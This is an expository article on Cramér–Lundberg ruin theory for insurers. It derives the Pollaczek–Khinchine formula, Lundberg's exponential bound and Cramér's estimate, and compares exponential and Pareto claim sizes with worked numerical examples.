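# Cramér–Lundberg ruin theory and ruin under heavy-tailed losses

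## The insurer's surplus and the probability of ruin

Ruin theory studies how likely an insurer is to run out of money. The insurer starts with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate, and pays claims that arrive at random times and in random amounts. Premiums more than cover claims on average, so the insurer's capital tends to grow over time, but a bad stretch of claims can still exhaust it. The central problem is to find the probability of ruin as a function of the starting capital. This probability depends heavily on how often very large claims occur. If the probability of a claim falls exponentially with its size, each extra unit of capital cuts the probability of ruin by a roughly constant factor. If it falls much more slowly, extra capital gives far less protection, and a single enormous claim typically causes ruin.

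Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011), in *Notes on risk theory*, point out that many problems about queues and storage are closely related to the ruin problem and can be solved with the same methods.

### Origins

The theory began with Filip Lundberg (1876–1965), a Swedish actuary who spent most of his working life running insurance companies. Englund and Martin-Löf write in their encyclopedia entry *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar* that he chose the subject of his 1903 doctoral thesis partly because it needed little time-consuming reading. The thesis modeled an insurer's total claims as what is now called a compound Poisson process (a random number of claims, each of random size) and derived a central limit theorem for it. In a 1909 paper, Lundberg assumed exponentially distributed gaps between claims. A. K. Erlang made the same assumption about telephone calls that year, according to a book review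 of Carl Philipson's *A Review of the Collective Theory of Risk*. Englund and Martin-Löf date Lundberg's study of the ruin probability to 1926, although textbooks often date the whole model to 1903.

Few people could read Lundberg's work because he wrote mostly in Swedish and in his own notation, before there was a general theory of random processes. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér understood it and reviewed it in 1926 and again in 1969. He named the subject "collective risk theory" in 1930 and rebuilt the theory more rigorously in monographs of 1930 and 1955. In 1957 E. Sparre Andersen presented a more general model to the International Congress of Actuaries in New York, in which the waiting times between claims could follow any distribution.

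### The surplus process

The Cramér–Lundberg model tracks one quantity, the insurer's surplus at time $t$:

$$R(t) = u + ct - \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} X_i .$$

Here $u$ is the starting capital, $c$ the premium income per unit of time, $N(t)$ the number of claims up to time $t$, and $X_i$ the size of the $i$-th claim. On a graph, the surplus rises in a straight line between claims and drops vertically at each claim.

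Claims arrive as a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$. Lemvig (2023), in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance*, builds this process up from short intervals: in a short time $h$ the chance of a claim is about $\lambda h$, the chance of two or more is negligible by comparison, and neither depends on the date or on what happened earlier. It follows that the number of claims in a period of length $t$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda t$,

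$$P(N(t)=n) = e^{-\lambda t}\frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!},$$

and that the waiting times between claims are independent, with exponential distributions of mean $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda = 1$, a unit of time passes without any claim 37% of the time and brings three or more claims about 8% of the time.

Martin-Löf and Sköllermo justify the Poisson model by starting from a large collection of independent policies, each with a small chance $p$ of producing one claim in a given year and otherwise producing none. They replace each policy's claim count with a Poisson count that has the same chance of being zero. This changes the result only if the Poisson count is two or more, which has probability of about $p^2/2$. For 10,000 policies with $p = 0.001$, the chance that the replacement changes anything is then at most about 0.5%. It also errs on the side of caution, because the Poisson count is never lower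 than the true one. The argument relies on independence and on large numbers of policies, and some risks have neither. Geiss and Geiss (2018), in *Non-Life Insurance Mathematics*, give the example of windstorms, which can be years apart, and suggest a different distribution for the waiting times between them.

Claim sizes are independent of one another and of the arrival times, and they all follow the same distribution. Its tail, $\bar F(x) = P(X > x)$, is the probability that a claim $X$ exceeds $x$. The mean claim size $\mu$ equals the area under the tail, $\int_0^\infty \bar F(x)\,dx$.

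A less familiar quantity is the moment generating function,

$$m(h) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{hX}\right],$$

an average in which, for positive $h$, large claims get exponentially large weight. Its derivatives at $h=0$ are the moments of $X$ (the mean, the mean square and so on), hence the name. For ruin theory the main thing is whether it is finite at all. If $m(h)$ is finite for some $h > 0$, then $\bar F(x) \le m(h)\,e^{-hx}$, so large claims are at least exponentially rare. If the tail falls more slowly than every exponential, $m(h)$ is infinite for every positive $h$. This decides whether the model can have an adjustment coefficient, the exponential rate at which the ruin probability falls with capital (by custom also written $R$, without the argument $t$).

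The same function makes it easy to handle total claims, $S(t)$. Given exactly $n$ claims, independence makes the moment generating function of their sum $m(h)^n$, and averaging over the Poisson number of claims gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{hS(t)}\right] = e^{\lambda t\,(m(h)-1)} .$$

Differentiating once and twice at zero shows that total claims have mean $\lambda t \mu$ and variance $\lambda t\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$.

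Expected claims per unit of time are therefore $\lambda\mu$, and actuaries write the premium rate as $c = (1+\theta)\lambda\mu$, where the safety loading $\theta$ is the fraction by which premium income exceeds expected claims. The net profit condition is $c > \lambda\mu$, or equivalently $\theta > 0$.

According to Lemvig, the main criticisms of the model are that it ignores differences between policyholders, their movement between companies, and seasonal and long-run trends in claims, and that it lets a successful insurer accumulate money forever, when its shareholders would want dividends. Lundberg had already seen this last problem and proposed letting the premium rate vary. Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, adds that the model ignores expenses, interest and reinsurance, and assumes that the insurer pays every claim immediately. Investment risk is probably the hardest omission to repair,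 because a fall in the markets reduces the value of the whole reserve at once. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo observe that pooling many policies does not even out this risk.

### Two insurers

Claims vary widely in size. Geiss and Geiss cite damage of 500 to 1,500 euros in a car park and a loss of 750 million euros across Europe from the storm Niklas in 2015. Comparing two insurers that differ only in the distribution of their claim sizes isolates its effect. Both receive claims at rate 1 with a mean size of 1 and charge premiums at rate 1.2, so each has a safety loading of 0.2.

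The exponential insurer has claims with tail $e^{-x}$. The Pareto insurer has claims with tail

$$\bar F(x) = \left(\frac{1.5}{1.5+x}\right)^{2.5},$$

which falls like a power of $x$ and is subexponential, meaning roughly that a sum of such claims is large only when one of them is. A typical claim is actually smaller for the Pareto insurer: the median is 0.48, against 0.69 for the exponential insurer. The tails cross at a claim size of about 2.4, and from there on they separate quickly.

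| Chance that a claim exceeds | Exponential insurer | Pareto insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 163 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 778 |

For exponential claims, $m(h) = 1/(1-h)$ is finite for $h < 1$, but for the Pareto claims $m(h)$ is infinite for every $h > 0$. The variances differ less, since $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ is 2 for the exponential insurer and 6 for the Pareto insurer. After 50 units of time, the expected gain is 10 for both, with a standard deviation of 10 for the exponential insurer and about 17 for the Pareto insurer. Comparing only means and variances would suggest that the Pareto insurer is somewhat riskier, but would miss most of what the table shows.

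### Ruin and its probability

Ruin occurs when the surplus first falls below zero. The ruin time is

$$T = \inf\{t > 0 : R(t) < 0\},$$

with $T = \infty$ if the surplus never does so. The ultimate ruin probability is $\psi(u) = P(T < \infty)$, and the finite-time ruin probability is $\psi(u,t) = P(T \le t)$. Both fall as starting capital or the safety loading rises. As $t$ grows, $\psi(u,t)$ increases towards $\psi(u)$.

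Finite-time ruin is closer to what regulators care about. The European Union's Solvency II directive, for example, requires insurers to hold enough capital that their assets cover their liabilities with a probability of at least 99.5%. Most of the theory nevertheless concerns $\psi(u)$, even though no insurer lasts forever. Chen defends this choice because the ultimate probability is much easier to handle mathematically and is an upper bound on the probability of ruin by any fixed date. If an insurer's $\psi(u)$ is acceptably low, so is its probability of ruin within ten years, though it may be holding more capital than a ten-year standard would require.

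### From continuous time to a random walk

Between claims the surplus only rises, so it can cross zero only when a claim occurs. To tell whether ruin happens, we therefore only need to check the surplus right after each claim. Since the surplus crosses zero in a jump, it lands below zero by an amount that actuaries call the deficit at ruin.

Let $W_k$ be the waiting time before the $k$-th claim. During that wait the insurer collects $cW_k$ in premiums, and then it pays $X_k$. The net loss over the cycle is

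$$Z_k = X_k - cW_k ,$$

and after $n$ claims the accumulated net loss is $S_n = Z_1 + \dots + Z_n$. The surplus just after the $n$-th claim is $u - S_n$, so ruin occurs exactly when some $S_n$ exceeds $u$:

$$\psi(u) = P\Big(\max_{n\ge1} S_n > u\Big).$$

The steps $Z_k$ are independent and have the same distribution, so $S_n$ is a random walk. (The survey *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* calls $S_n$ the "net payout".) The average step is $\mu - c/\lambda$, and the net profit condition holds exactly when this average is negative. The ruin probability is therefore a tail probability of the maximum of a random walk with negative drift.

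The average step is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ for both insurers. About 45% of the exponential insurer's claims exceed the premiums collected since the previous claim, compared with about 39% of the Pareto insurer's. The Pareto insurer's walk therefore moves down more often, but occasional very large upward steps raise its average step to the same value.

Nothing in this restatement needs the waiting times to be exponential, and Sparre Andersen's generalization rests on that. Thorin, in *An Outline of a Generalization*, recounts how he reduced the ruin problem to a countable list of inequalities, one per claim, and then derived an equation for the probability of survival, $\phi(u) = 1-\psi(u)$, by looking at the first claim. Suppose it comes at time $v$ and has size $x$. The insurer survives it only if $x \le u + cv$, and then it starts afresh with capital $u + cv - x$. Averaging over both unknowns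 gives

$$\phi(u) = \int_0^\infty \int_0^{u+cv} \phi(u+cv-x)\,dF(x)\,dK(v),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of claim sizes and $K$ that of waiting times.

### Why premiums must exceed expected claims

If premiums fall short of expected claims, the average step of the walk is positive. By the law of large numbers, $S_n/n$ converges to this average, so $S_n$ grows without limit and eventually exceeds any starting capital, making ruin certain.

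Ruin is also certain in the break-even case, $c = \lambda\mu$, if the steps have finite variance, but the law of large numbers doesn't prove it. The average step is zero, so the law gives only that $S_n/n$ tends to zero, which could happen even if the walk stayed below $u$ forever. Geiss and Geiss use the central limit theorem instead. For any $m > 0$, the probability that $S_n$ exceeds $m\sqrt n$ approaches a positive number as $n$ grows, so with positive probability $\limsup S_n/\sqrt n \geq m$. Changing finitely many steps does not affect this limsup, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law the event has probability zero or one. Its probability must therefore be one, and the walk eventually passes every level, including $u$.

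This proof fails when claims have infinite variance, as very heavy-tailed claims can. In *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition*, Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys (2023) give a proof that doesn't require finite variance. They subtract a small amount $\varepsilon$ from every claim above a level $a$ that claims sometimes exceed. An insurer facing these reduced claims makes a small profit on average and always has at least as much surplus as the real insurer, so its probability of survival is an upper bound on the real one. With no starting capital, this bound is $\varepsilon P(X > a)/\mu$, the fraction by which the reduction lowers the mean claim. For exponential claims of mean 1 with $a = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is below 0.4%. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the real probability of survival must be zero. This also holds with more starting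 capital, which multiplies the bound by a factor that stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

In Sparre Andersen's model, an insurer whose premiums only match its expected claims is certain to be ruined eventually, unless every claim exactly equals the premiums collected since the last one. Poisson arrivals rule out that exception. Capital can still delay ruin for a very long time. Suppose claims are exponential with mean 1 and arrive at an average rate of 1 per unit of time. If the insurer charged 1 instead of 1.2 and started with 100, it would take about 5,000 units of time for the standard deviation of its total claims to equal its starting capital.

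With a positive safety loading, the walk drifts to minus infinity, so it has a highest point, and $\psi(u)$ tends to zero as $u$ grows. Even an insurer with no starting capital has some chance of survival. Otherwise the walk would be certain to rise above its starting level and then above each new high point, so it could not have a highest point. Both insurers have a positive safety loading at a premium rate of 1.2. They also share an arrival rate and an average step, so any difference between their ruin probabilities must come from the shape of the claim distribution.

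## The exact ruin formula

When claims arrive as a Poisson process, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the exact ruin probability. Felix Pollaczek published it in 1930 as a result about queues, and Aleksandr Khinchin recast it in probabilistic terms two years later. To derive it for an insurer, we split the maximum accumulated net loss into independent pieces and work out their number and sizes.

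### Record losses

The accumulated net loss $S_n$ starts at zero and drifts downwards in the long run, but it may rise first. A record occurs whenever it exceeds every earlier value, including the starting value of zero. Suppose the net loss after successive claims is −0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 2.1 and 1.0, and never exceeds 2.1. The second claim sets a record 0.8 above the starting value, and the fourth sets a record 1.3 above that. These increases add up to the maximum, 2.1, so ruin occurs if the insurer started with less than that. The increases, $L_1, L_2, \dots$, are usually called ladder heights.

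What happens after a record depends only on later claims and waiting times, which are independent of everything before. Each record is therefore a fresh start. The chance of a further record is always the same number $p$, and the sizes are independent with a common distribution. The number of records $K$ then has a geometric distribution,

$$P(K=n) = p^n(1-p), \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

which holds, according to *Khintchine-Pollaczek formula for random walks whose steps have one geometric tail* (2011), for any random walk whose chance $p$ of ever rising above its starting point is less than one. Ruin means that the records add up to more than the starting capital:

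$$\psi(u) = P(L_1 + \dots + L_K > u).$$

We still need to find $p$ and the distribution of the record sizes. An insurer with no initial capital is ruined at the first record, so $p = \psi(0)$ and $L_1$ is that insurer's deficit at ruin.

### The chance and the size of a record

Lemvig obtains both from a single equation. Fix a number $x \ge 0$ and let $g(u)$ be the probability that an insurer with capital $u$ is eventually ruined with a deficit greater than $x$. Now consider a short time $h$:

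- With probability of about $1-\lambda h$ there is no claim, and the capital grows to $u + ch$.
- With probability of about $\lambda h$ there is one claim, of size $y$. If $y \le u$, the insurer carries on with capital $u-y$. If $y$ lies between $u$ and $u+x$, ruin occurs but the deficit is too small to count. If $y > u+x$, the deficit is large enough.

The chance of two or more claims is negligible. Adding up the cases, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives

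$$c\,g'(u) = \lambda\left[g(u) - \int_0^u g(u-y)\,dF(y) - \bar F(u+x)\right],$$

and integrating from 0 to $u$ turns this into

$$\frac{c}{\lambda}\big(g(u)-g(0)\big) = \int_0^u \bar F(y)\,g(u-y)\,dy - \int_0^u \bar F(x+y)\,dy .$$

Now let $u$ grow. The net profit condition makes $\psi(u)$ tend to zero, and $g(u)$ can't exceed $\psi(u)$, so it tends to zero too. The first integral also vanishes, because $g(u-y)$ is small unless $y$ is close to $u$, and there $\bar F(y)$ is small. What remains is

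$$g(0) = \frac{\lambda}{c}\int_x^\infty \bar F(y)\,dy .$$

Setting $x = 0$ gives the chance of a record,

$$\psi(0) = \frac{\lambda\mu}{c} = \frac{1}{1+\theta}.$$

With no starting capital, the ruin probability depends only on the safety loading, so it is 83.3% for both the exponential insurer and the Pareto insurer. The first claim is more likely to ruin the exponential insurer than the Pareto insurer, but later claims exactly offset this difference.

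Dividing $g(0)$ by $\psi(0)$ gives the distribution of a record's size:

$$\bar F_I(x) = P(L > x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\int_x^\infty \bar F(y)\,dy .$$

The amount by which a new record exceeds the old one has the integrated tail distribution, whose density at $x$ is $\bar F(x)/\mu$, the claim tail divided by the mean claim. This distribution puts extra weight on large values because large claims are more likely to set records. If we also keep track of the surplus just before ruin, we find that the claim responsible for a record has density $x f(x)/\mu$, where $f$ is the density of ordinary claims. A claim of size 10 is therefore ten times as likely to set a record as a claim of size 1. Part of the record-setting claim brings the net loss back up to its old record, and the rest takes it above that level. The dividing point is equally likely to be anywhere along the claim.

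For the exponential insurer, the claim behind a record has mean size 2 and the record itself has mean size 1. For the Pareto insurer these means are 6 and 3. Exponential claims have an integrated tail identical to their own tail, $e^{-x}$. For the Pareto claims, integration lowers the exponent by one:

$$\bar F_I(x) = \left(\frac{1.5}{1.5+x}\right)^{1.5}.$$

One Pareto claim in 163 exceeds 10, but so does one record in 21.

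### The formula

Write $\rho = 1/(1+\theta)$ for the chance of a further record. Averaging over the number of records gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula,

$$\psi(u) = (1-\rho)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\rho^n\,\overline{F_I^{*n}}(u).$$

Here $F_I^{*n}$ is the $n$-fold convolution of the integrated tail distribution, which is simply the distribution of the sum of $n$ independent records, and the bar denotes its tail. To find the tail for two records, consider the first one. Either it exceeds $u$ by itself, or it has some size $y \le u$ and the second must exceed $u - y$. Averaging over $y$ gives

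$$\overline{F_I^{*2}}(u) = \bar F_I(u) + \int_0^u \bar F_I(u-y)\,dF_I(y).$$

The same step adds the third record and each one after it. The ruin probability is a geometric mixture of these tails, with weight $(1-\rho)\rho^n$ on $n$ records.

The weights, which are the probabilities of each number of records, are the same for both insurers. With a safety loading of $\theta = 0.2$, the chance of no record is 1/6, the chance of ten or more is 16%, and the average number is $1/\theta = 5$. The average record size is 1 for the exponential insurer and 3 for the Pareto insurer, so the highest point of the net loss averages 5 and 15 respectively.

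Kyprianou (2013), in *Gerber–Shiu Risk Theory*, also derives the formula with Laplace transforms, which replace a distribution by the average of $e^{-sX}$ and so turn convolutions into ordinary products. If $M$ is the highest point of the net loss, counting the starting value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-sM}\right] = \frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-sL}]} .$$

Expanding the fraction as a geometric series gives one term for each possible number of records. *On matrix exponential approximations of the infimum of a spectrally negative Levy* (2012) credits Beneš, Kendall and Dubourdieu with independently discovering this interpretation.

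Poisson arrivals are needed only to find $\rho$ and the integrated tail, where the chance of a claim in the next instant must not depend on the past. In Sparre Andersen's model, which allows general waiting times, the number of records is still geometric, but the probability of a further record and the distribution of its size usually have no such simple expression. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, describe how a more elaborate tool, the Wiener–Hopf factorization, extends results about large $u$ to that model.

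### Exponential claims

The formula contains an infinite series, but for exponential claims it collapses to a single term. Mark the running total of the records as points on a line, and for the moment let the records continue forever. Their sizes are independent and exponential with mean $\mu$, so the points form a Poisson process with rate $1/\mu$. In reality the records stop at each point with probability $1-\rho$, independently of the rest. Keeping each point of a Poisson process with probability $1-\rho$ leaves another Poisson process, with rate $(1-\rho)/\mu$, and the first point kept is where the records stop. So if there is any record at all, the highest point of the net loss has an exponential distribution with rate $(1-\rho)/\mu$. Multiplying by the chance $\rho$ of a first record gives

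$$\psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+\theta}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta u}{(1+\theta)\mu}\right).$$

Rolski (2010), in *Some Problems in the Theory of Risk*, reaches the same result by solving a differential equation for the survival probability. For the exponential insurer it becomes $\psi(u) = 0.833\,e^{-u/6}$:

| Starting capital | Ruin probability of the exponential insurer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
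| 50 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Adding capital of about 14 times the mean claim cuts the ruin probability by a factor of ten, however much the insurer already has. To bring the probability down to 0.5%, the insurer needs starting capital of about 31 times the mean claim. Halving the safety loading to 0.1 raises this to about 57 times.

Few other claim distributions give such a simple formula. In an example from Rolski, each claim is the sum of two independent exponential amounts with the same mean, and $\psi(u)$ is a difference of two exponential terms. More generally, the series simplifies for phase-type distributions, which describe the time a random process takes to pass through a finite number of exponential stages. These are all light-tailed, so they don't include Pareto claims. *Approximation of Ruin Probabilities via Erlangized Scale Mixtures* (2017) replaces the integrated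 tail with a distribution from a class of mixed distributions, for which it gives explicit ruin formulas. The replacement need not correspond to any possible claim distribution. The density of an integrated tail never increases, because a claim tail never does, but the density of the replacement may.

### Waiting times in a queue

The same formula gives the waiting time in a queue with a single server. Suppose customers arrive as a Poisson process, one every 1.2 minutes on average, and each takes a random time to serve, with a mean of 1 minute. A customer's wait equals the previous customer's wait plus that customer's service time, minus the gap between their arrivals, or zero if this is negative. Service times correspond to claims and gaps between arrivals to premiums, so the wait changes from one customer to the next by a step with the same distribution as the insurer's net loss $Z_k$,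 except that the wait can't fall below zero.

If the first customer doesn't wait, applying this rule $n$ times shows that customer $n+1$'s wait is the largest of zero, the latest step, the sum of the latest two steps, and so on up to the sum of all $n$. The steps are independent and have the same distribution, so reversing their order doesn't change the distribution of this maximum. The wait therefore has the same distribution as the largest of $0, S_1, \dots, S_n$. As $n$ grows, this maximum approaches the highest point of the whole random walk, so the long-run chance of waiting more than $u$ minutes is exactly $\psi(u)$.

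The queue also helps explain why $\psi(0)$ doesn't depend on the shape of the claim distribution. On average, 1 minute of work arrives every 1.2 minutes, so the server is busy 5/6 of the time, whether service times are exponential or Pareto. Poisson arrivals come at random moments, so 5/6 of customers find the server busy and have to wait. The shape does affect how long they wait. The average wait over all customers is 5 minutes with exponential service times and 15 minutes with Pareto ones.

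A theorem about long waits in a queue is therefore a theorem about ruin, and researchers often treat the two together. The thesis *Two-Barrier Problems in Applied Probability* computes the ruin probability numerically for heavy-tailed claims with an upper limit, and equates it with the tail of the waiting time. A preprint by Asmussen describes how claims behave before ruin and gives similar results for queues.

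### Two ways for the records to add up

With large starting capital, the ruin probability depends on how likely a sum of records is to be very large.

For the exponential insurer, a single record exceeds 50 with probability about 2 × 10⁻²². Two records together exceed 50 about 51 times as often as one, and ten records together about 6.5 billion times as often. The ruin probability at a starting capital of 50 is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so almost all of it must come from many records adding up to more than 50.

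For the Pareto insurer, a single record exceeds 50 with probability 0.5%, and two together do so only 2.15 times as often. At 100 the ratio is 2.08. The second record mostly helps by providing another chance of one very large value. That chance alone is enough for a lower bound on the ruin probability. If any record exceeds $u$, so does the sum, and the chance that some record exceeds $u$ before the records stop is

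$$\frac{\bar F_I(u)}{\theta + \bar F_I(u)} .$$

With a starting capital of 50, this is 2.4%, so the Pareto insurer is at least 120 times as likely to be ruined as the exponential insurer.

Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller (2004), in *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes*, distinguish two regimes according to whether there is a positive number $R$ with

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{RL}\right] = 1 .$$

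If the equation has a positive solution $R$, giving large records exponentially more weight offsets the chance that the records stop, and the ruin probability falls like $e^{-Ru}$. For the exponential insurer, the equation is $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{1-R} = 1$, so $R = 1/6$, which matches the rate in the closed form. For the Pareto insurer, the equation has no solution because the average exponential weight is infinite for every positive $R$. The Pareto records are subexponential, and for such records the ruin probability falls in proportion to the integrated tail.

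## The adjustment coefficient and Lundberg's exponential bound

The equation that separates the two regimes involves record losses, but we can turn it into an equation about claims. A record has density $\bar F(x)/\mu$, and integrating $e^{hx}$ against this density gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{hL}] = (m(h)-1)/(\mu h)$. The condition $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[e^{RL}] = 1$ therefore becomes

$$\lambda\,(m(R)-1) = cR .$$

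Actuaries call the positive solution $R$, if there is one, the adjustment coefficient or Lundberg exponent. When it exists, the ruin probability satisfies Lundberg's inequality,

$$\psi(u) \le e^{-Ru},$$

for every starting capital $u$. Rolski traces bounds of this kind to work that Lundberg published between 1926 and 1934.

### One root or none

To see how many solutions the equation can have, move everything to one side:

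$$\kappa(h) = \lambda\,(m(h)-1) - ch .$$

Let $D(t) = S(t) - ct$ be the net loss up to time $t$, meaning total claims minus total premiums, so that the surplus is $u - D(t)$. The formula for total claims gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{hD(t)}] = e^{\kappa(h)t}$, so $\kappa(h)$ is the exponential rate at which the mean of $e^{hD(t)}$ grows or shrinks.

The function is zero at $h=0$, and its slope there, $\lambda\mu - c$, is negative by the net profit condition. Its second derivative, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X^2e^{hX}]$, is positive, so the function is convex. It therefore falls below zero at first. If it returns to zero, it is rising at that point and keeps rising afterwards, so it has at most one positive root.

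For the exponential insurer, $\kappa(h) = h/(1-h) - 1.2h$. The curve dips to about −0.009 near $h = 0.09$, crosses zero at $h = R = 1/6$, and goes to infinity as $h$ approaches 1. Rolski shows that a root always exists when $m(h)$ grows without limit as $h$ approaches the end of the range where $m(h)$ is finite. This condition holds for exponential and gamma claims, and for any claims with an upper limit. If every claim were exactly 1, the average claim would be the same, but $R$ would be 0.354, more than twice the exponential insurer's value.

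The equation has no root for lognormal claims, as for Pareto claims, because $m(h)$ is infinite for every positive $h$. It also has no root if $m(h)$ is finite up to some limit $h_c$ but $\kappa$ stays negative all the way to $h_c$. In that case, Spielmann (2017) shows in *Classification of the Bounds on the Probability of Ruin for Lévy Processes* that the bound $\psi(u) \le e^{-h_c u}$ still holds.

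### Proving the inequality with a fair game

The shortest proof uses a martingale, a random process whose expected future value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Rolski credits Gerber (1973) with applying martingales to this problem and Kingman (1964) with applying them to queues.

The martingale here is $G(t) = e^{RD(t)}$. It starts at 1, jumps up with each claim and shrinks as premiums come in. Over a further time $s$, the net loss changes by an amount that is independent of the past and has the same distribution as $D(s)$. Since $\kappa(R) = 0$, the average of $e^{RD(s)}$ is 1, and so

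$$\mathbb{E}[G(t+s) \mid \text{history up to } t] = G(t)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{RD(s)}\right] = G(t) .$$

Now think of $G$ as a gambler's fortune, and suppose the gambler stops playing at the ruin time $T$, or at a fixed time $t$ if ruin hasn't happened by then. By the optional stopping theorem, no rule for quitting a fair game can change the expected fortune if it uses only past information and has a deadline. (We need the deadline because $T$ may be infinite.) Splitting the expected fortune according to whether ruin has happened gives

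$$1 = \mathbb{E}\big[G(T);\,T\le t\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[G(t);\,T>t\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot\,;A]$ counts outcomes outside $A$ as zero. The last term can't be negative, so the other term is at most 1. At ruin the net loss exceeds the starting capital, so $G(T) > e^{Ru}$. Therefore

$$1 \ge e^{Ru}\,P(T\le t),$$

and letting $t$ grow without limit gives $\psi(u) \le e^{-Ru}$. In gambling terms, ruin means that the player has turned a fortune of 1 into more than $e^{Ru}$, and in a fair game without debts the chance of doing that is at most $e^{-Ru}$.

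With starting capital of 50, the exponential insurer's bound is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with an exact ruin probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴.

A small change to the proof gives a better bound for ruin by a fixed date. For $h > R$ the average of $e^{hD(t)}$ grows, but dividing by that average, $e^{\kappa(h)t}$, produces another martingale. Repeating the argument gives

$$\psi(u,t) \le e^{-hu + \kappa(h)t},$$

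and we can choose whichever $h$ makes the right side smallest. For the exponential insurer with capital of 50 and a horizon of 50 units of time, the best choice is $h \approx 0.33$. The bound is then about 8.5 in a million, roughly 28 times lower than the bound for ultimate ruin.

### Cramér's sharper estimate

The proof drops the outcomes in which ruin has not happened by time $t$. This costs nothing in the end, because the net loss of a surviving insurer drifts to minus infinity and $G(t)$ shrinks to zero. The proof also ignores the deficit at ruin, and that is where the bound loses accuracy. If we keep the deficit, $Y$, the inequality becomes an identity, which Spielmann also uses:

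$$\psi(u) = \frac{e^{-Ru}}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{RY}\mid T<\infty\right]} .$$

If claims are exponential with mean 1, the part of the claim that exceeds the surplus at ruin is also exponential with mean 1, however large the surplus was just before. The denominator is therefore $1/(1-R) = 6/5$, and we recover the exact formula $\psi(u) = \tfrac56 e^{-u/6}$.

For other claims the deficit's distribution depends on the starting capital, and usually has no simple form. Cramér showed that the denominator nevertheless settles down as $u$ grows:

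$$\psi(u) \sim C e^{-Ru}, \qquad C = \frac{c-\lambda\mu}{\lambda m'(R) - c},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. For the exponential insurer, $m'(R) = 1/(1-R)^2 = 1.44$, so $C = 0.2/0.24 = 5/6$, as it should be.

The modern derivation, which Rolski credits to Feller, uses renewal theory. This is the study of events that recur after independent random intervals, such as replacing a light bulb whenever it burns out. Long after the first bulb is installed, the expected number of replacements in a given period depends only on the length of the period and the average lifetime of a bulb.

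To use this for ruin, consider the first record loss. It comes with probability $\rho$. Either it exceeds $u$, or it has some size $y \le u$ and leaves the insurer to start again with capital $u-y$:

$$\psi(u) = \rho\,\bar F_I(u) + \rho\int_0^u \psi(u-y)\,dF_I(y) .$$

This looks like a renewal equation with record sizes in place of lifetimes, but the weights $\rho\,dF_I(y)$ add up to only $\rho$, because the records may stop. Lemvig multiplies the whole equation by $e^{Ru}$, which gives a record of size $y$ the weight $\rho e^{Ry}\,dF_I(y)$. $R$ is exactly the number that makes these new weights add up to 1. By the renewal theorem, $e^{Ru}\psi(u)$ then converges to a constant, which works out to $C$. The same reweighting, known as exponential tilting, describes how claims are distributed on the paths that lead to ruin. In the rare case where $m(R)$ is finite but $m'(R)$ is infinite, the limit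 is zero, and the ruin probability falls somewhat faster than $e^{-Ru}$.

Cramér's estimate can be accurate even when capital is small. Rolski tests it on claims drawn with equal probability from three exponential distributions, with means of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, when the premium rate and the claim rate are both 1. The estimate is $0.551\,e^{-0.485u}$. It is 10% too low at $u=0$ and 2.5% too low at $u=1$, and the error stays below 1% once capital exceeds 2.8 times the mean claim. At $u=1$, Lundberg's bound exceeds the true ruin probability by 77%. Cramér's estimate is exact for every $u$ only when claims are exponentially distributed.

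An estimate that is slightly too low is awkward for an insurer that wants a guarantee. Rolski therefore also gives bounds on both sides,

$$a_-e^{-Ru} \le \psi(u) \le a_+e^{-Ru},$$

where $a_-$ and $a_+$ are the smallest and largest values, over all levels $x$, of $1/\mathbb{E}[e^{R(L-x)}\mid L>x]$. They limit how much the deficit at ruin can matter. In his example they come to 0.515 and 0.611, so the ruin probability is known to within about 19% at any level of capital. For exponential claims both equal 5/6.

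The exponential formula sometimes gives an upper bound for other claim distributions. Suppose that, given that a claim exceeds any level, its expected excess over that level is at most the mean claim $\mu$. Rolski shows that the ruin probability is then at most that for exponential claims with the same mean. Claims of a fixed size satisfy this condition. For the Pareto insurer, the expected excess grows with the level, so the exponential insurer's ruin probability is instead a lower bound.

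### What capital and loading buy

Lundberg's inequality gives a simple rule for setting capital. To keep the ruin probability below a target $\beta$, it is enough to hold

$$u = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{R} .$$

The capital needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$. For the exponential insurer, a target ruin probability of 1% requires capital of 28, one in 10,000 requires 55, and one in a million requires 83. Using the bound instead of the exact formula adds 1.1 units to the capital this insurer needs, whatever the target.

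An insurer with a fixed amount of capital can also use the rule in reverse, first computing the $R$ it needs and then the premium rate that produces it, $c = \lambda(m(R)-1)/R$. With exponential claims, capital of 50 and a target ruin probability of 0.5%, the required $R$ is 0.106, and a safety loading of 12% is enough.

With exponential claims of mean 1, $R = \theta/(1+\theta)$, and changing the loading has a large effect:

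| Safety loading | $R$ | Ruin probability with capital of 50 | Capital for a ruin probability of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 9.7 × 10⁻³ | 57 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 31 |
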